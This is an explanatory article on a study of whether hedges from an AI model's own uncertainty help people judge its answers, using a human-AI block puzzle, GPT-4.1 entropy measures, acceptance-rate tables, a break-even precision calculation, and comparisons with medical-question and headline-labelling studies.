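A person and an AI build a pattern of four blocks together. The person, called the Helper, sees the target pattern but not the available blocks. The AI, called the Worker, sees 24 similar-looking blocks but not the target. The Helper describes a block and where it goes, and the Worker picks one, places it and replies. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral" and two blocks match that description, the Worker may place the wrong one without either partner noticing.

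The conversations were recorded in the team's earlier study, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people solved these puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Poelitz and colleagues used only the first two puzzles from sessions in which the Helper couldn't see the Worker's board. GPT-4.1 picked the intended piece on 36% of the turns in those puzzles, compared with 53% of all the turns the team scored.

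They recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, who read the recordings from the Helper's side. For each of the Worker's replies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the Worker had picked the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose to proceed, have the move changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only proceeding counts as accepting. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, with 41 to 43 people in each:

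| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original reply, which was often vague or repeated the Helper's own words |
| Described | The original reply plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed |
| Hedged | The described reply, with a hedge on about half of the wrong turns and on no right ones |
| Self-hedged | The described reply, with the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high |
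| Visible board | The original reply and a view of the Worker's board |

The Hedged condition placed hedges only on wrong answers, which no real system could do because it would have to know which answers are wrong. The condition shows what well-placed hedges can achieve, while the Self-hedged condition, in which the model places the hedges itself, shows what a developer could do today.

### From the model's uncertainty to a hedge

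The researchers had to add the hedges because models rarely produce them. On recorded turns with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. All three expressed doubt in general terms less than 1% of the time.

To measure GPT-4.1's uncertainty, Poelitz and colleagues sent it a separate request with the same conversation and board, and asked for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They summarised the 24 probabilities as a single number, the entropy:

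H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one piece and about 3.18 when it gives all 24 pieces equal probability. The Worker's reply got a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34. The researchers chose that threshold so that hedges would appear on 51% of turns, about as often as GPT-4.1 made mistakes in the original recordings. Matching the rate does not ensure that the hedges fall on the mistakes.

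Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, not how likely it is to be wrong. A model that gives two pieces 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 and gets no hedge. If it instead gives one piece 50% and five others 10% each, its entropy is 1.50 and it gets a hedge, although its best guess is just as likely to be right.

Similar pieces cause trouble in practice too. With vaguer instructions, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 made more mistakes and their entropy rose. Filling the board with look-alikes lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points at each step but raised entropy by only 0.05 to 0.19. The models often moved their highest probability from the right piece to a look-alike and stayed almost as sure as before. A hedge based on entropy will miss many of these mistakes.

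Of the 42 turns flagged using the model's own uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. But 64% of all the turns in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have been nearly as precise. The probability GPT-4.1 gave to the piece it placed distinguished correct placements from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.65 over all 554 scored placements, but only 0.50, no better than chance, on the study's turns.

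### What participants accepted

The last column below counts a decision as good if the participant accepted a right piece or didn't accept a wrong one. It is calculated from the acceptance rates and the Worker's 36% accuracy.

| Condition | Right pieces accepted | Wrong pieces accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 | 43% |
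| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 | 56% |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 | 67% |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 | 54% |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 | 68% |

With generic replies, participants accepted wrong pieces as readily as right ones. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong pieces by 21 points, though the Worker sounded no less sure. Participants could see the target and check the description against it, whereas people in the medical study could not check an answer from its text alone.

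Perfectly placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong pieces by another 20.7 points, a barely significant drop (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right pieces fell by 4.9 points, which wasn't significant. People who saw these hedges decided about as well as people who could see the board. They also enjoyed the conversation less, rating its smoothness at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for generic replies. A company that judged the Worker by user ratings would therefore have preferred the generic replies, which led to the worst decisions.

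The self-placed hedges made the Worker sound just as unsure but didn't improve decisions. The Self-hedged group accepted wrong pieces 6.9 points less often than the Described group and right pieces 18.5 points less often, but neither difference was significant. The gap between how often people accepted right pieces and how often they accepted wrong ones was significantly smaller in the Self-hedged group than in the Hedged group.

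Grouping the turns by whether they had a hedge shows where the two designs differ. Each cell compares acceptance of the same turns in the Described group, which saw no hedges, and in the hedged group.

| Turns | Perfect hedges | The model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | none | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
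| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The researchers report only one of these changes in acceptance as significant, the fall from 59% to 34% (p = 0.014). The fall from 57% to 41% could be due to chance (p = 0.22). They ran no separate test on the fall from 87% to 49%, but the drop across all right turns together was not significant (p = 0.09). They report no test of the rise from 56% to 62%.

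The fall in acceptance from 87% to 49% is large, but it comes from only 13 turns. Without a hedge, people accepted the right pieces in those turns more often than other right pieces (87% against 69%), probably because the description clearly matched the instruction. So the hedges happened to be on pieces that people already judged well, where acceptance could drop the most. With 13 different turns, the loss might have been much smaller. Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles had the same weakness, because they used a few items to represent a whole type of answer.

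The task is also unusual because participants judged recorded moves, so accepting a mistake never spoiled a puzzle they were working on. The Worker was also wrong almost two-thirds of the time, so a participant who accepted nothing would have made good decisions on 64% of turns, more than the Described or Self-hedged groups did.

The poor results for a model's own uncertainty don't seem to be limited to puzzles. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants who saw the model's uncertainty as a single percentage accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 77% of the right ones, compared with 52% and 83% for those who saw no uncertainty. Accuracy was 61.7% with the percentage and 65.7% without it. The difference wasn't significant, but the study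 was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### The balance for 100 hedges

Suppose a model adds 100 hedges, 69 of them on wrong answers. Using the falls that Poelitz and colleagues report in the text, 15.8 points for wrong answers and 37 for right ones, the hedges change what people accept as follows:

Wrong answers no longer accepted: 69 × 0.158 = 10.9

Right answers no longer accepted: 31 × 0.37 = 11.5

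People avoid about 11 mistakes and lose about 11 right answers, so the hedges achieve nothing overall. The precision at which they begin to help follows from setting the gain equal to the loss. Let q be the precision, w the fall in acceptance for wrong answers and r the fall for right ones. The two sides balance when q × w = (1 − q) × r, which gives:

q = r ÷ (r + w) = 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.158) = 0.70

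The model's 69% falls just short of that. The calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad, however, and they seldom are. If accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, the balance point becomes r ÷ (r + k × w):

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one | Precision at which hedging begins to pay |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 82% |
| The same | 70% |
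| Twice as much | 54% |
| Three times | 44% |
| Five times | 32% |

In the puzzle, rejecting a correct piece was probably less harmful than accepting a wrong one. When people in the Self-hedged group didn't accept a piece, they asked for an explanation or gave a more specific instruction about 63% of the time, which would take a little time in a live game. With a medical question, a needless hedge might lead someone to do a web search, while a wrong dose could do far more harm. A developer who sets the threshold for hedging is therefore judging, at least implicitly, how much harm each kind of mistake does.

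Better models don't necessarily make hedging easier to justify. The researchers also tested a rule that hedges whenever a model's entropy is at or above its own median, using turns with images:

| Model | Share of its placements that were wrong | Precision of the hedges | How much worse a wrong answer must be for hedging to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 53% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 47% | 2.6 times |
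| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 45% | 2.9 times |

The last column uses the formula above and assumes that people react to every model's hedges as they did to GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.5's entropy separated its right and wrong placements better than GPT-4.1's did, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.55. A smaller share of GPT-5.5's hedges still fell on wrong placements, because it made fewer mistakes. As a model becomes more accurate, its uncertainty measure has to improve too, or a larger share of its hedges will fall on right answers.

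The 70% figure is a rough guide, because it depends on how strongly people react to hedges. If the model's own hedges had cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 25 points, as hedges placed only on errors did, the balance point would be 60%. For the hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical study, it would be much lower, at 26% for first-person wording and 43% for impersonal wording, because those hedges reduced the acceptance of right answers far less. A developer would need to measure how much the actual wording reduces actual users' acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

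### Whether unhedged answers gain credibility

So far, the calculation counts only hedged answers. Once an AI hedges some answers, users may assume the rest are safe. The Self-hedged group accepted unhedged mistakes 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the Described group. About six in ten unhedged answers were wrong, and the rule hedged about half of all turns. So for every 100 hedged answers there would be about 100 unhedged ones, of which people would accept roughly four more wrong ones and one more right one. That would turn the even balance into a small loss, but the 6-point rise may be due to chance.

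Only one of the four comparisons shows unhedged mistakes gaining credibility. In another, perfectly placed hedges lowered the acceptance of unhedged mistakes from 51% to 37%. In the medical study, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers accepted fewer unhedged mistakes than people who saw no hedges, and impersonal hedges made no difference.

A hedge may make people more careful with the answers around it by reminding them that the AI makes mistakes, but it may also make them trust those answers more by suggesting that the AI is sure of whatever it doesn't hedge. The perfect hedges always fell on pieces that didn't match the instruction, so participants had good reason to distrust the Worker in general. Many of the self-placed hedges fell on pieces that did match, which would have taught participants less about the Worker's mistakes. This explanation fits the results, but nobody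 has tested it.

The evidence that unmarked items gain credibility is stronger for news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried a label saying fact-checkers disputed them. The label lowered belief in the labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.011. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check.

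The effect was larger when the researchers used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. With no stamps, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. With stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Pennycook and colleagues show with a probability model that someone who doesn't know which headlines fact-checkers have looked at can reasonably infer that an unstamped headline is more likely to be true. When the researchers also stamped checked true headlines "TRUE", people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group with no stamps was.

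Headline labels are based on a fact-checker's findings, whereas a hedge is based only on the model's uncertainty, so the effect may be weaker for chatbots. Marking uncertain words could still mislead in the same way. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw GPT-4o mini's answers with its less certain words highlighted agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for those shown no uncertainty information, but they were no more accurate. They may have read the unhighlighted words as reliable, though the study did not test that. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes another way to score the uncertainty of individual passages, warns about this inference. Such scores are lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, so the unmarked errors may be the ones the model is most confident in.

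The remedy that worked for headlines would require the AI to mark which answers have been checked. A label such as "high confidence" is a poor substitute, because people can mistake it for a check. One of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the same team's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels only slightly changed how accurate people thought an answer was, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether it was right.
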